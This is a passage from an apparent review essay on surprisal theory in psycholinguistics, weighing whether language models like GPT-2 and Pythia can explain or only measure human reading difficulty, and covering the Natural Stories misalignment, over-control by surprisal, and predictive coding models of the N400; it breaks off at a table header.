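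Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald make a broader case in "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models", which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 2026 with 25 commentaries. They argue that predicting upcoming language from context is central to comprehension, and that psycholinguists could not have made many of their advances without large language models. The studies of rare words are an example, since researchers could not get such small probabilities by asking people.

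Futrell and Mahowald regard language models as model systems, not as replacements for linguistic theory. Their role is roughly that of fruit flies in genetics, which researchers study to learn about heredity in general while recognizing that flies differ from people. Language models show, for instance, that a system can learn a great deal of grammar from graded statistical patterns in text.

This defence differs from Levy's. On Levy's account, only word probabilities affect reading times, so a psycholinguist doesn't need to know how a language model computes them. But geneticists use fruit flies as a model system so that they can study the flies' inner workings, and a language model is of limited use in that role if nobody understands how it works.

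## The case that an opaque model cannot support a computational-level explanation

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that psycholinguists gave up part of an explanation when they began taking probabilities from large language models. They accept that people slow down at improbable words and that language models predict reading times. They object to the common argument that GPT-2 can help explain human reading because surprisal theory belongs to Marr's computational level. On this view, the theory needn't specify how anyone arrives at the probabilities, so any model that estimates them well will do.

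### The argument

The argument begins with Marr's requirement that a computational-level account let us work out properties of a function without knowing the algorithm that computes it. For example, once we know that a cash register adds, we know that the order of the goods can't change the total, whether the register works in decimal or binary. A comparable account of reading would describe what readers work out from the words, what knowledge they use, and what must be true of any system that does the same job.

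A researcher who computes surprisal with a language model has also chosen an algorithm. GPT-2 splits words into pieces, represents the pieces as lists of numbers and combines them, and a model of another design does this differently. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues complain that researchers choose a model because its surprisals fit reading times or its text seems human, and seldom because they think people process language as it does.

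We can distinguish the properties of a cash register from those of addition, the function it computes. Carrying digits is part of how a decimal register works, whereas the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum because of how addition is defined. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think nobody can make this distinction for a large language model. Suppose GPT-2 gives *was* a high surprisal after "The hiker found the dog". Any good predictor of English might do the same, because people usually find objects rather than facts. Or the surprisal might be high because of a peculiarity of GPT-2, such as giving too much weight to the last two words. A researcher who can't tell which explanation is right doesn't know what the high surprisal implies about readers.

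They conclude that surprisal from a large language model supports neither a computational-level theory nor an algorithmic one. Nobody can state the properties of the function the model computes, and most researchers don't vary the algorithm to see what difference it makes.

This argument draws on multiple realizability, an idea that Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made famous: very different mechanisms can produce the same mental state or perform the same function. Many surprisal theorists conclude that they may use whichever language model is convenient, but Buxó-Lugo and colleagues warn that similar surprisals may come from dissimilar computations. They would treat two models as interchangeable only if the models were functionally equivalent, meaning that their training data may differ but all later processing must be identical. This standard is far stricter than Marr's. A decimal register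 and a binary one would fail it, although both add. The argument is more convincing without this standard, since a theorist can know which properties belong to addition without requiring that two registers work identically.

### Three language models and 3,085 sentences

To show how much the processing differs, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three language models of similar size. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M predict each word from the words before it. RoBERTa fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides, so the researchers put a blank at the end of each unfinished sentence and used RoBERTa's probabilities for that blank. The human data came from the cloze norms that include the example of the man who hated bees, which contain 3,085 sentences and about 52,000 different answers.

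All three models process text in layers. Each layer revises a list of numbers that represents the context, and an output step turns the last layer's list into probabilities for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the output step to an intermediate layer's list to get the next-word probabilities that would result if processing stopped there.

In every model, the last layer's predictions matched people's responses most closely. Pythia had the highest rank correlation with cloze probability, at 0.452. Its Pearson correlation with people was 0.425, while its Pearson correlation with GPT-2 was 0.92, so Pythia shares about 85% of its variance with GPT-2 and about 18% with people. Some of that gap may come from the human data, which are sparse for answers that few people gave. Agreement was also worse for these answers, and good estimates matter most to surprisal theory when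 words are improbable.

The models reached their outputs in different ways. The words that people had supplied became gradually more probable from layer to layer in Pythia, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa their probabilities changed sharply between the last two layers.

In a further experiment, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues gave the models 2,398 sentence beginnings and counted how many of the ten words or word pieces that each layer ranked highest were in an English dictionary. This experiment didn't use people's answers. One beginning described Easter Island's ecosystem when Europeans discovered it, and broke off after "was suffering from the effects of". An early layer of Pythia ranked strings of brackets and backslashes highest, while the top ten in its last layer included *climate*, *disease* and *starvation* along with *the* and *a*. RoBERTa's last layer included *deforestation*, *pollution* and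 *erosion*. GPT-2 already ranked *the* and *a* at the top in its first layer.

Averaged over all the sentences, Pythia's share of real words started very low, rose, and levelled off around the tenth of 13 layers. RoBERTa's started high, fell in the middle layers, where rare character sequences and punctuation dominated, and then rose again. GPT-2's stayed fairly high except for a dip just before the end.

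Part of this difference comes from how the logit lens works. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table of numbers to encode words at the start and decode them at the end, so an early layer, which is still close to the input, tends to decode as words. Pythia has separate tables, which Buxó-Lugo and colleagues suggest is why it starts low. The brackets are therefore poor evidence that Pythia uses different information about Easter Island. But other evidence supports the general conclusion that language models solve the same task in different ways. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) compared models' internal representations by their shared linguistic features, and found that how a model processes language depends more on its family and generation than on its size or specific architecture.

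### Whether the route matters

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) defines Marr's computational theory as a mathematical description of the desired transformation from inputs to outputs. By this definition, systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs compute the same function, and whatever happens between their layers belongs to the algorithmic level. If GPT-2 and Pythia agree closely despite computing their outputs differently, they resemble two cash registers that add in different ways. Under Levy's causal bottleneck, too, only the resulting probability can affect difficulty. The experiments on layers therefore don't refute surprisal theory, which concerns only outputs.

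The models' outputs give the critics a stronger argument. A correlation of 0.92 leaves room for disagreement, and the shape of the curve that Shain and colleagues found depended on the language model they used, so a researcher needs a reason to prefer one model over another. Shain and colleagues trusted GPT-2 partly because it fit reading times better, but a better fit is not evidence that the model represents what readers know.

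Some evidence also suggests that how a model processes a word internally predicts reading times. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that how long people take to read a word is related to the layer at which a language model resolves it. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) measured how far each word pushes a model's internal state off the path set by the preceding words. This measure had a correlation of only 0.044 with surprisal. Compared with words low on both measures, words high only on surprisal took about 4% longer to read, and words high only on the new measure took about 0.8% longer.

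If a word's difficulty depended only on its probability, the internal path shouldn't help to predict reading times. But a language model's surprisal only estimates the reader's, and a measure taken from inside the model could help by making up for errors in that estimate. So the 0.8% is only a weak reason to doubt the causal bottleneck, and it doesn't show that readers go through similar steps.

A computational-level claim supports fewer inferences than people sometimes draw from it. If surprisal theory is true, a researcher can predict which of two words will take longer to process, and Levy's derivation explains that the slower word requires a larger revision of the reader's beliefs. The researcher can't infer whether the reader was considering one analysis or several, or what took up the time. A theory can be right about which beliefs a reader ends up with and still not explain how long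 it takes to reach them. Hoover, Sonderegger and colleagues (2023), in *The plausibility of sampling as an algorithmic theory of sentence processing*, point out that nobody had shown an incremental parsing algorithm that directly predicts longer processing for more surprising words. Their own candidate algorithms, which repeatedly guess at an analysis, do take longer for more surprising words, but their running time rises faster than surprisal.

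Some researchers doubt that the levels separate neatly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that extends computational-level analysis to the processing steps themselves, by asking which steps would be best given limited time and memory. To explain reading this way, a researcher has to specify those limits, which are partly facts about the algorithm.

### Which words are hard, and how people process them

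Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips (2026) raise a historical objection in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's defence of language models. They compare surprisal theory to the derivational theory of complexity, which excited psycholinguists in the 1960s.

Linguists at the time derived sentences from simpler underlying forms by rules called transformations. One transformation made a sentence passive, and another made it negative. According to the derivational theory of complexity, a sentence was harder to process the more transformations its derivation contained, so "The window wasn't broken by the boy" should be harder than "The boy broke the window". Experimenters tested this with ratings and with reading times for whole sentences, and some early results were encouraging. But other predictions were wrong. For example, "The window was broken" needed one more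 step than "The window was broken by someone", because a rule had to delete "by someone", but people don't find the shorter sentence harder.

Nair and Phillips compare surprisal theory to the 1960s theory that measured a sentence's complexity by counting transformations. Both try to connect an overall measure of difficulty to an overall measure of linguistic complexity, using the best technology of their time. The measurements are now much finer, with eye movements and brain responses recorded for single words, and language models estimate complexity far better than transformation counts did. Nair and Phillips think the 1960s work produced some lasting findings about which constructions are harder than others, and they regard the finding that unlikely words are harder as a similar core insight.

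The comparison is a little unfair to surprisal theory. Many supporters of the derivational theory supposed that listeners carry out mental operations corresponding to the transformations, so the shorter passive counted against their theory. Surprisal theory doesn't specify any operations, so experiments on mental operations can't count against it in the same way. But Nair and Phillips see that omission as the problem. They want to know what computations the mind performs at each word, which has been psycholinguists' main question since the 1960s, whereas language model probabilities help to show which words are hard to predict.

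Nair and Phillips argue that answering the "which" question won't answer the "how" question, because effects of predictability can come only from probabilities in a language model but may have several causes in people. A reader may find *butter* easy after "He spread the warm bread with" because butter was likely, because *bread* and *spread* had already brought butter to mind, or both. A language model's probability mixes these influences. Nair and Phillips also cite findings that language models fail to reproduce human responses to sentences that swap who did what to whom, and to some sentences that seem acceptable at first but aren't. Controlled experiments revealed such patterns in people without large language models, and researchers have often explained them with simpler models whose parts they could interpret.

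### Resnik's verdict at each level

*Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026), a commentary on the same article, is harsher. Resnik takes a model to be something whose parts and relations correspond to those of the system it models, and looks for such correspondences at each of Marr's levels.

He thinks language models are clearly not models of people at the implementational level. The researchers who developed neural networks deliberately turned away from biology, and today's designers make little use of what neuroscientists have learned about the brain since.

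Resnik finds the case for language models poorly motivated at the algorithmic level. Futrell and Mahowald expect that systems facing the same hard problem will be driven towards similar mechanisms. Resnik replies that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Similarly, a computer can produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, by working upwards from the start or by breaking each number down into earlier ones. Resnik also questions the analogy with model organisms. Medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets' lungs resemble ours, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that language models share a mechanism with people.

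Resnik then imagines two aliens who arrive on Earth, take a year or less to read almost everything ever written, and become brilliant conversationalists. They let scientists examine their brains. Resnik sees no reason to expect what happens in their brains to correspond to what happens in ours.

Resnik calls the claim problematic at the computational level. Evolution adds new abilities to old parts, so a single elegant function may not underlie everything people do with language. Even if one did, researchers would still have to connect it to processes that run in real time across many specialised parts of the brain. This is the least damaging of the three verdicts. Marr allowed that an explanation at one level can be useful while the others are missing, so the remaining work is not a fault in the explanation.

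Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that they would love to study the aliens. They argue that scientists who study dolphins would learn a great deal about catching prey from sharks whose brains were easy to examine, including which of their assumptions held only for dolphins. They also expect more convergence than Resnik does. Resnik thinks that language breaks down into very different subproblems, while they cite evidence that people process sounds, syntax and meaning together. They also cite recent work that found unexpected similarities between the design of models like GPT-2 and theories of working memory in reading.

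Their reply about the sharks is good, but it depends on being able to examine the sharks. Futrell and Mahowald accept that language models are still hard to interpret, but reject the view, which they attribute to some AI researchers, that systems this complicated can never be explained. They point to experiments in which researchers alter a model's internal states and observe how its output changes. If such work succeeds, much of the opacity that troubles Buxó-Lugo and colleagues will prove temporary.

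Resnik's objections matter less to a surprisal theorist who follows Levy than to Futrell and Mahowald. Levy only needs a language model's probabilities to resemble a reader's, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to anything inside a person. Resnik himself recommends language models as tools, including as stand-ins for readers' next-word probabilities.

### The misaligned stories

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues use the Natural Stories corpus as a cautionary example. It contains ten stories, totaling 10,256 words, that researchers wrote or edited to read naturally while including unusually many rare syntactic constructions. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) counts 181 people who read the stories in a self-paced task and 95 who read them in the Maze task. More than 120 papers cite the corpus, and many tests of surprisal have relied on it.

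The self-paced reading times in the original release of languageMIT's *Natural Stories Corpus* were misaligned by one position, so each time was assigned to a neighbouring word. The maintainers announced the error in the corpus's repository on 12 May 2025, corrected the data and recommended that researchers rerun their analyses. In 2020 they had fixed a smaller error of the same kind, which affected the words after position 230 in one story.

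Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think that rerunning the analyses does not address the main problem. Researchers believed they were explaining the effort people spent on one word, but the reading times came from a different word, and surprisal still predicted them well enough to satisfy the researchers. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues question what anyone has learned from a measure's success if it works about as well when matched to the wrong word.

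Spillover is much of the answer, because in self-paced reading much of the delay a word causes appears on the words that follow. Before anyone announced the error, Boyce and Levy (2023) had found in *A-maze of Natural Stories* that a word's surprisal affected its own self-paced reading time and the next word's by roughly equal amounts. They said spillover is probably worse in most self-paced data, since Smith and Levy had found most of the effect one or two words later.

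The misalignment could explain this oddity. If each recorded time really belonged to the following word, then the apparent effect of a word on its own reading time was really an effect on the next word, and the apparent effect on the next word was really an effect on the one after that. This would match what Smith and Levy found. The notice doesn't give the direction of the error, but if it had gone the other way, people would have been slowing down for words they hadn't yet seen.

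The error didn't affect the Maze data, which come from the same stories. In the Maze task, people must fit each word into the sentence before choosing it, so there is little spillover. Boyce and Levy found that each bit of surprisal added about 10 to 25 milliseconds to the time for the word itself, and very little to the time for the next word. In the self-paced data, the effect was only 1 or 2 milliseconds per bit. So the effect of surprisal does depend on which word one measures, provided that the task separates the time spent on one word from the time spent on the next.

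The episode also has little to do with opacity. Boyce and Levy's analysis included a 5-gram model, which is transparent, and the misalignment was no easier to notice with that model. With length and frequency also in the regression, the 5-gram model accounted for 0.7% of the variation in self-paced reading times and GPT-2 for 1.1%. In the Maze data the figures were 16% and 25%. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues are right that researchers relied too heavily on fit. When a successful analysis explains about 1% of the variation, researchers can easily miss a mistake about which word people were reading, whether the probabilities come from a neural network or a table of counts.

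### What makes a model opaque

Ryan Cotterell shares some of the critics' worries but rejects their argument. In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, he objects that if the choice of an algorithm spoiled the test of a computational-level theory, nobody could ever test one. Any test requires measuring something, and every measuring device works in some particular way.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the problem is specific to black boxes. Cotterell replies that they never define a black box or give a criterion by which a transformer (the type of neural network used in GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa) is one and a probabilistic grammar isn't. Cotterell doubts that the two differ in kind.

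He may be right about that, but a difference of degree is enough for the critics. Hale could say how much of the surprisal at *you* in "the man who you saw" came from the rarity of the clause type and how much from the choice among its possible subjects. Nobody can yet do this for GPT-2's surprisals in general. A grammar with a hundred thousand rules learned from text would be harder to understand than Hale's, and a transformer becomes easier to understand as methods for interpreting it improve. Whether a model counts as a black box therefore depends on what people currently know about it and on the terms in which they want an explanation.

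People call a language model opaque when they don't know its training text, how it computes its outputs, or how its probabilities relate to human knowledge. These gaps can occur separately, and they have different consequences for the argument.

Not knowing what text a model was trained on is a practical problem. Shain and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 had seen their test passages but couldn't check. With Pythia, researchers can search the training data in the form the model received it. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) describes this data, about 300 billion tokens from a collection called the Pile. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues still treat Pythia as a black box, and they regard differences in training data as incidental, so their argument can't depend on the training text being unknown.

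Their experiments concern how the models compute their outputs. But we can learn about the function a model computes without examining its internals. With a sealed cash register, we could ring up the same goods in a different order and see whether the total changed. Similarly, a researcher can remove *that* from "The hiker found that the dog was" and see how much the surprisal of *was* increases. Such tests never cover every sentence, and knowing the internal computation would make it easier to generalise from them. Still, a complete description of Pythia's layers would be an algorithmic-level account of Pythia, and it wouldn't show whether readers' expectations depend on the same things as Pythia's surprisal.

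The argument depends on our not knowing how the model's probabilities relate to human knowledge. Even if we understood a transformer perfectly, it might owe some of its success to a memory for exact phrases that no reader has, and its surprisals would then be a poor guide to what readers expect. Cotterell largely agrees with the critics on this point. He writes that even if surprisal theory is purely computational, its supporters must say what the language model is supposed to approximate. His own answer is the reader's internal language model. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues similarly ask researchers to state which models they consider cognitively plausible and which aspects of a model matter to their question.

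A transparent grammar doesn't automatically pass this test. Hale took the main probabilities in one of his grammars from a small sample of newspaper text, and few readers can have learned English that way. But he did say that he thought the grammar and people shared the same rules. When a grammar predicts the extra difficulty of "the man who you saw" at *you*, and people have more trouble at *saw*, the mismatch is evidence against a stated claim about readers. Someone who got the same result from GPT-2, without having said what it shares with readers, could blame the model and try another.

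## The case for language models as measuring instruments only

A psycholinguist can use a language model without claiming that it has anything in common with readers. Trott and colleagues use one to measure distributional predictability, which is how predictable a word is from the patterns of words in text alone. They liken this measure to word frequency. People read common words faster, so a researcher testing whether concrete nouns are easier than abstract ones chooses equally common sets of each. Using word counts this way doesn't require treating them as a theory of reading. Trott and colleagues would likewise control for surprisal when studying other causes. Resnik similarly recommends language models as tools but rejects them as models of people.

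### When predictability is a confound

A confound is something that varies along with the factor a researcher meant to test and could produce the result by itself. Suppose that after reading "When the steel ball smashed into the glass vase", people read "the vase broke" faster than "the ball broke". Their physical experience of glass and steel could explain the difference, but so could the fact that people write about broken vases more often than broken balls, a pattern readers could learn without seeing anything break.

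Trott and colleagues think researchers should suspect that predictability is a confound when they measure responses to language that differs between conditions and make a claim about a cause other than word statistics, such as innate grammar or physical experience. The threat is greater if surprisal differs between the conditions and also predicts the responses, both of which researchers can check. Predictability isn't a confound in a study of how people learn from word statistics, because it is what the study is about. It also isn't a confound if researchers only want to show that an effect exists, without saying what causes it.

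Ignoring predictability can also hide an effect. Rohde and colleagues found that people sometimes process sentences faster when they are informative. A sentence about chopping carrots with a shovel instead of a knife is informative partly because *shovel* is unexpected. If informativeness speeds readers up and low probability slows them down, the two effects may cancel out.

### Matching sentences and adjusting regressions

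Researchers can control for predictability by choosing sentences that have the same surprisal in every condition. In a Dutch example from Slaats and Martin, an n-gram model assigns 15.4 bits to *goldfish* in a sentence meaning "A goldfish was lying in the street" and 14.9 bits to *men* in the ungrammatical equivalent of "A men was lying in the street". Such pairs could be used to test whether grammatical errors slow readers down regardless of predictability. But the goldfish sentence is also strange, for a different reason, and Trott and colleagues warn that sentences chosen for their matching surprisal may not be typical of what the researcher wants to study.

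Researchers who use language models only as measuring instruments generally prefer to adjust for surprisal in the analysis. They compare two regressions, as they would to measure a language model's fit to reading times, but both regressions include surprisal as a control and only the second includes the experimental condition. If the second regression fits reliably better, surprisal doesn't fully account for the effect of the condition. If it fits no better, surprisal is enough to account for the effect.

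The choice of language model depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. Trott and colleagues recommend models trained only to predict text, since further training on people's ratings of answers adds information that isn't in the word patterns. They would start with the largest open model available. If even that model can't account for an effect, that strengthens the case that people need something besides word statistics. If it can account for the effect, the researcher should try smaller models, because the largest ones were trained on far more text than any person reads.

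### Two tests of plausibility

In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) recorded the N400 from 50 people who read 125 sentence beginnings with four kinds of ending. For example, "On his vacation, he got some much needed" ended in *rest*, *relaxation*, *sun* or *airlines*. Other participants rated how plausible each sentence was.

The researchers scored each predictor by twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding it to a regression. Plausibility alone scored 114.5, and GPT-3 surprisal alone scored 126.6. Adding plausibility to a regression that already included surprisal scored only 1.9, which could easily be chance (p = 0.715 after correction for multiple tests). Trott and colleagues therefore conclude that surprisal fully explains the effect of plausibility on the N400.

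The margin is narrower than that description suggests. Both predictors together score 128.5, so adding surprisal to plausibility would gain about 14. The plausibility ratings also predicted most of what surprisal predicted about the N400, and the two had a correlation of 0.85. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a single process of prediction may underlie both effects. That is a claim about mechanism, which a measuring instrument can't establish. Trott and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, say only that word statistics are enough to produce such an effect, so explaining it doesn't require a separate process for judging plausibility.

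Plausibility ratings predicted how people interpreted pronouns better than GPT-3 did in experiments by Jones and Bergen. Participants read sentences such as "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke" and answered the question "What broke?" Another group rated the plausibility of each interpretation. The researchers measured GPT-3's preference by replacing *it* with *the rock* or *the vase* and comparing the probabilities of *broke*. In Trott and colleagues' reanalysis, the control variables accounted for 3.2% of the variation in answers. Adding GPT-3's preference raised this to 40.7%, while adding plausibility ratings instead raised it to 87.4%.

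A second experiment measured reading times on a continuation that contradicted one interpretation, for example by saying that the vase was still intact. The controls accounted for 47.1% of the variation on their own, 49.7% with surprisal added, and 52.5% with plausibility added. In the original analysis, surprisal didn't significantly improve the prediction, but plausibility did so just after the contradiction.

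Trott and colleagues take these results as evidence that people resolve pronouns using something beyond language statistics, such as reasoning or physical experience. This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one old language model, and a better one might match the ratings more closely. OpenAI had also trained this version of GPT-3 on examples of following instructions, and Trott and colleagues now advise against using models trained this way for this purpose.

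An effect that remains after controlling for surprisal can still come from word statistics. *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) found that the statistics of a word and its close neighbours predict reading times even after accounting for surprisal in the full context. If the N400 isn't linear in surprisal, as *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* suggests, a researcher who assumes a linear effect when controlling for surprisal could also mistake what is left over for an effect of plausibility or grammar.

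### Whether a metric needs a mechanism

Slaats and Martin object that surprisal is a metric and doesn't explain how people understand language. They imagine a visitor to a foreign country who passes the same three-word sign every day. The visitor learns to predict the third word from the first two but still doesn't know what the sign means.

Trott and colleagues partly agree, but reply that reading times and scalp voltages don't mean anything by themselves either. A measurement becomes informative when it is plausibly linked to something of theoretical interest and an experiment relates it to another variable, such as whether a sentence describes a plausible event. Surprisal can then show whether word statistics vary with plausibility, even if it isn't evidence about how people read.

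They answer the complaint about opacity in a similar way. Researchers may not know how a language model arrives at a probability, but they know that it learned to predict words, and with an open model they can find out what text it learned from. Knowing this is enough to ask whether someone could acquire a sensitivity to plausibility from text alone.

This is a good answer to a question about learning, but many reading experiments are designed to find out what people do when they reach a particular word. Readers of "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" have presumably learned from experience with English that *found* usually takes an object. Showing that a language model could learn the same fact doesn't tell us whether those readers have to repair a mistaken structure at *was*.

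### How a control can remove a real effect

Suppose that probability has no effect on reading times at all. Readers slow down at *was* only because they must repair the structure, and repairs take longer the more firmly they had settled on the wrong one. They settle on it more firmly after verbs that nearly always take a plain object. A language model trained on English also assigns *was* a higher surprisal after those verbs, because other continuations are more common. An experiment with four verbs might then produce these invented results:

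| Sentence | Surprisal of *was* | Reading time at *was* |
|---|---|---|
| With *that*, any of the four verbs | 2 bits | 300 ms |
| Without *that*, verb A | 4 bits | 330 ms |
| Without *that*, verb B | 5 bits | 345 ms |
| Without *that*, verb C | 6 bits | 360 ms |
| Without *that*, verb D | 7 bits | 375 ms |

People take 52.5 milliseconds longer on average without *that*, and a regression with only the condition in it recovers this effect. Every reading time in the table equals 270 + 15 × surprisal, so the condition adds nothing once surprisal is in the regression. A researcher following the procedure above would conclude that surprisal fully explained the effect, although repair caused all of the delay.

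Controlling for surprisal here is over-control, which means adjusting for something that carries the effect one wants to measure. Word frequency rarely causes this problem in such an experiment, because the same verb can appear with and without *that*. Surprisal does, because removing *that* changes which structures are possible, and this changes the probability of *was*. Holding surprisal constant therefore also holds part of the syntax constant.

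The condition would also drop out of the regression if Levy were right and syntax slowed readers only by making *was* improbable. Syntax would still be a cause of the delay, but through probability. The regression can't distinguish this case from one in which readers repair the sentence and probability has no effect. Trott and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that word statistics are sufficient. But they also describe such results as "deflationary", and it would be easy to take one as evidence that syntax doesn't matter.

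Slaats and Martin show in simulations that surprisal reflects syntax. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 27 words and trained a neural network on them. They then trained a second network on the same sentences with the words in each one shuffled, which kept the word frequencies but destroyed the structure. On new grammatical sentences, the average surprisal was 1.86 bits for the first network and 2.88 for the second. A third network, trained on a version of the language in which objects came before verbs, averaged 3.29 bits on sentences in the original word order.

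When the networks were trained on film subtitles instead of the invented language, the gap between ordinary and shuffled training shrank to 0.58 bits, and the two sets of surprisals correlated at 0.91. Most of the variation came from word frequency. So in ordinary text, controlling for surprisal may remove only a little of the effect of syntax at most words. But these networks were small, and larger ones learn more about structure. The average is also a poor guide to garden-path sentences, which experimenters design so that syntax produces most of the difference in surprisal.

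Slaats and Martin point out another disadvantage of syntactic predictors. To build one, a researcher must choose a theory of grammar and a parsing strategy, and usually has to assume that readers never misparse a sentence. An error in any of these makes the predictor worse. Surprisal is computed from the text itself and reflects syntactic patterns whichever theory is right. When a regression includes both predictors, surprisal can explain more of the data because it measures syntax better than the syntactic predictor does.

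Removing the overlap between the predictors beforehand, by predicting the condition from surprisal and keeping only the remainder (residualization), doesn't solve the problem. *Back to the Future* (2025), a study of language production, warns that this can change what the variable means. In the hiker example, the remainder would be the part of omitting *that* unrelated to the probability of *was*, and it is hard to say what that part would be.

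A better approach is to estimate the effect of surprisal from other sentences, as Timkey and colleagues do. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* applies this method to subject-verb agreement errors, using 100 unrelated sentences from the same experiments. Suppose unrelated sentences gave an estimate of 4 milliseconds per bit in the example above. The average difference of 3.5 bits would then account for 14 of the 52.5 milliseconds, and surprisal would leave the other 38.5 unexplained. This assumes that a bit adds the same time in both kinds of sentence, but the linear version of surprisal theory already assumes this.

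### Whether reviewers should ask for surprisal

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues advise reviewers not to ask "uncritically" for surprisal from the latest language model as an extra control. They argue that language models aren't interchangeable. If they're right, adding one model's surprisal to a regression doesn't control for a single well-defined quantity. Over-control is a more concrete reason for their advice, because an author who adds surprisal to satisfy a reviewer may lose a real syntactic effect without either of them being able to tell.

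*Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) controls for GPT-2 surprisal when testing whether keeping syntactic information in memory slows readers, partly because expectation may confound the effect. *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading* (2025) studies brain responses to a word's syntactic depth, the number of grammatical links between it and the root of the sentence. It controls for both GPT-2 surprisal and how surprising the word's syntactic category is. Both controls contain syntactic information, so an effect of depth that remains after including them is fairly persuasive, but it would be hard to interpret the result if the effect disappeared.

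Trott and colleagues don't recommend the control for every experiment either, only when word statistics could threaten the claim. They disagree with Buxó-Lugo and colleagues mainly about how to choose the language model. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues want researchers to say which models they find cognitively plausible, while Trott and colleagues choose a model by its training data and how well it predicts. Trott and colleagues' approach makes more sense for a claim about what people could learn from text, because a model needn't resemble a reader to show that the text contains the information. When the claim is about syntax during reading, a reviewer who asks for a surprisal control should also ask how much of the syntactic effect it is likely to remove.

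A language model's opacity matters less when the model is used as an instrument than when it is offered as a theory. A researcher can use GPT-2 to find out whether word patterns differ between two sets of sentences without knowing how it computes probabilities. But opacity makes it hard to tell what controlling for the model's surprisal removes. With a small grammar like Hale's, a researcher could subtract the part of a word's surprisal that comes from a change of structure and control only for the rest. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) takes a step in this direction by entering lexical and syntactic surprisal into its regressions separately. Most studies use a single surprisal value per word from GPT-2, so when a syntactic effect disappears after they control for it, nobody can tell whether they have removed a confound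 or the effect itself.

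## The case for theories that specify the processing mechanism

Some psycholinguists accept that probability affects reading but think a theory must specify what readers do with it. Copeland and Payne (2026), in *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, distinguish predictability from prediction. How predictable a word is depends on the text before it, while prediction is something a reader does before reaching the word. Researchers can use a language model to measure predictability without any theory of how people predict.

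Nair and Phillips think surprisal helps show which words are hard but not how people process them, and they want psycholinguists to build probability into process models. A process model specifies what a reader represents, the steps that change those representations, and which step the reading times or brain responses reflect.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain interprets its input, studied most widely in vision. It works a little like video compression, which stores the changes between frames rather than every frame in full. A predictive coding model of reading has separate levels for letters, words and meanings. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and only the part it fails to predict, the prediction error, passes upwards.

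Copeland and Payne describe a three-step cycle. A level first revises its interpretation, using the error from below and the predictions from above. It then calculates how much remains unpredicted, and finally sends a new prediction down. As the cycle repeats, the interpretation improves and the errors shrink.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has read "He spread the warm bread with" and expects something edible. The meaning level predicts the feature "edible" at a strength of 0.8, and *butter* supplies it at 1, so the error is 0.2. If each cycle halves the error, the successive errors of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on add up to 0.4. If the next word is *socks* instead, it supplies the feature "worn on the feet" at 1, but the predicted strength was 0. That error starts at 1 and adds up to 2, five times as much.

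Nour Eddine, Brothers and colleagues (2024) built a working model of this kind in *A predictive coding model of the N400*, treating the N400 as the prediction error for words and their meanings. They found that this error responds to the same things as the N400: properties of individual words, priming by an earlier word, the context, and combinations of these. They also argue that the cycle explains the N400's time course, since the error grows as information about the word arrives and shrinks as the reader settles on a meaning. Surprisal is a single number for each word, so it can't explain why a brain response rises and falls.

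A larger response to unexpected words is weak evidence for predictive coding, because many theories predict one. Michaelov and colleagues found that GPT-3 surprisal predicted the N400 better than any other measure they tried. They consider this result highly compatible with predictive coding, but it is just as compatible with surprisal theory. More specific tests are possible when a model predicts where and when brain activity changes. *An implemented predictive coding model of lexico-semantic processing* (Wang, Nour Eddine and colleagues, 2025) applies its model to activity in one part of the left temporal lobe as people read.

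Nair and Phillips report that a predictive coding model by Ohams and colleagues (2026) also explains reading times on ordinary text about as well as language models of similar size. Nair, like Resnik, is one of that model's authors, so this isn't a neutral assessment. If the result holds up, it is important because it would mean that a model can fit reading times as well as a language model does while its internal quantities have a stated psychological meaning.

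Copeland and Payne find that predictive coding agrees with much of the evidence, including the smaller N400 and shorter reading times for predictable words. It is harder to reconcile with a positive brain response at the front of the scalp, which appears when a word is plausible but isn't the one the reader expected. The theory also allows the brain to give an error more or less weight depending on how reliable the input seems. Nobody has settled how this weighting works, so researchers can adjust it to accommodate results that don't fit the theory. Copeland and Payne conclude that predictive coding is useful but probably isn't the only core mechanism of language comprehension.

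### Retrieving a word's meaning and integrating it

Brouwer and colleagues build on the idea that the N400 reflects retrieving a word's meaning and the P600 reflects integrating that meaning into an interpretation. They treat retrieval and integration as successive operations that both depend on context.

They tested this with German texts from an earlier experiment, in which the same word followed three different contexts. Thirty-one people read the texts in a self-paced task, and a separate group had read them while electrodes recorded their brain responses. Both brain responses in the table are relative to those in the first context.

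| Before "he opened the menu" | N400 at *menu* | P600 at *menu* | Reading time for *menu* |
|---|---|---|---|
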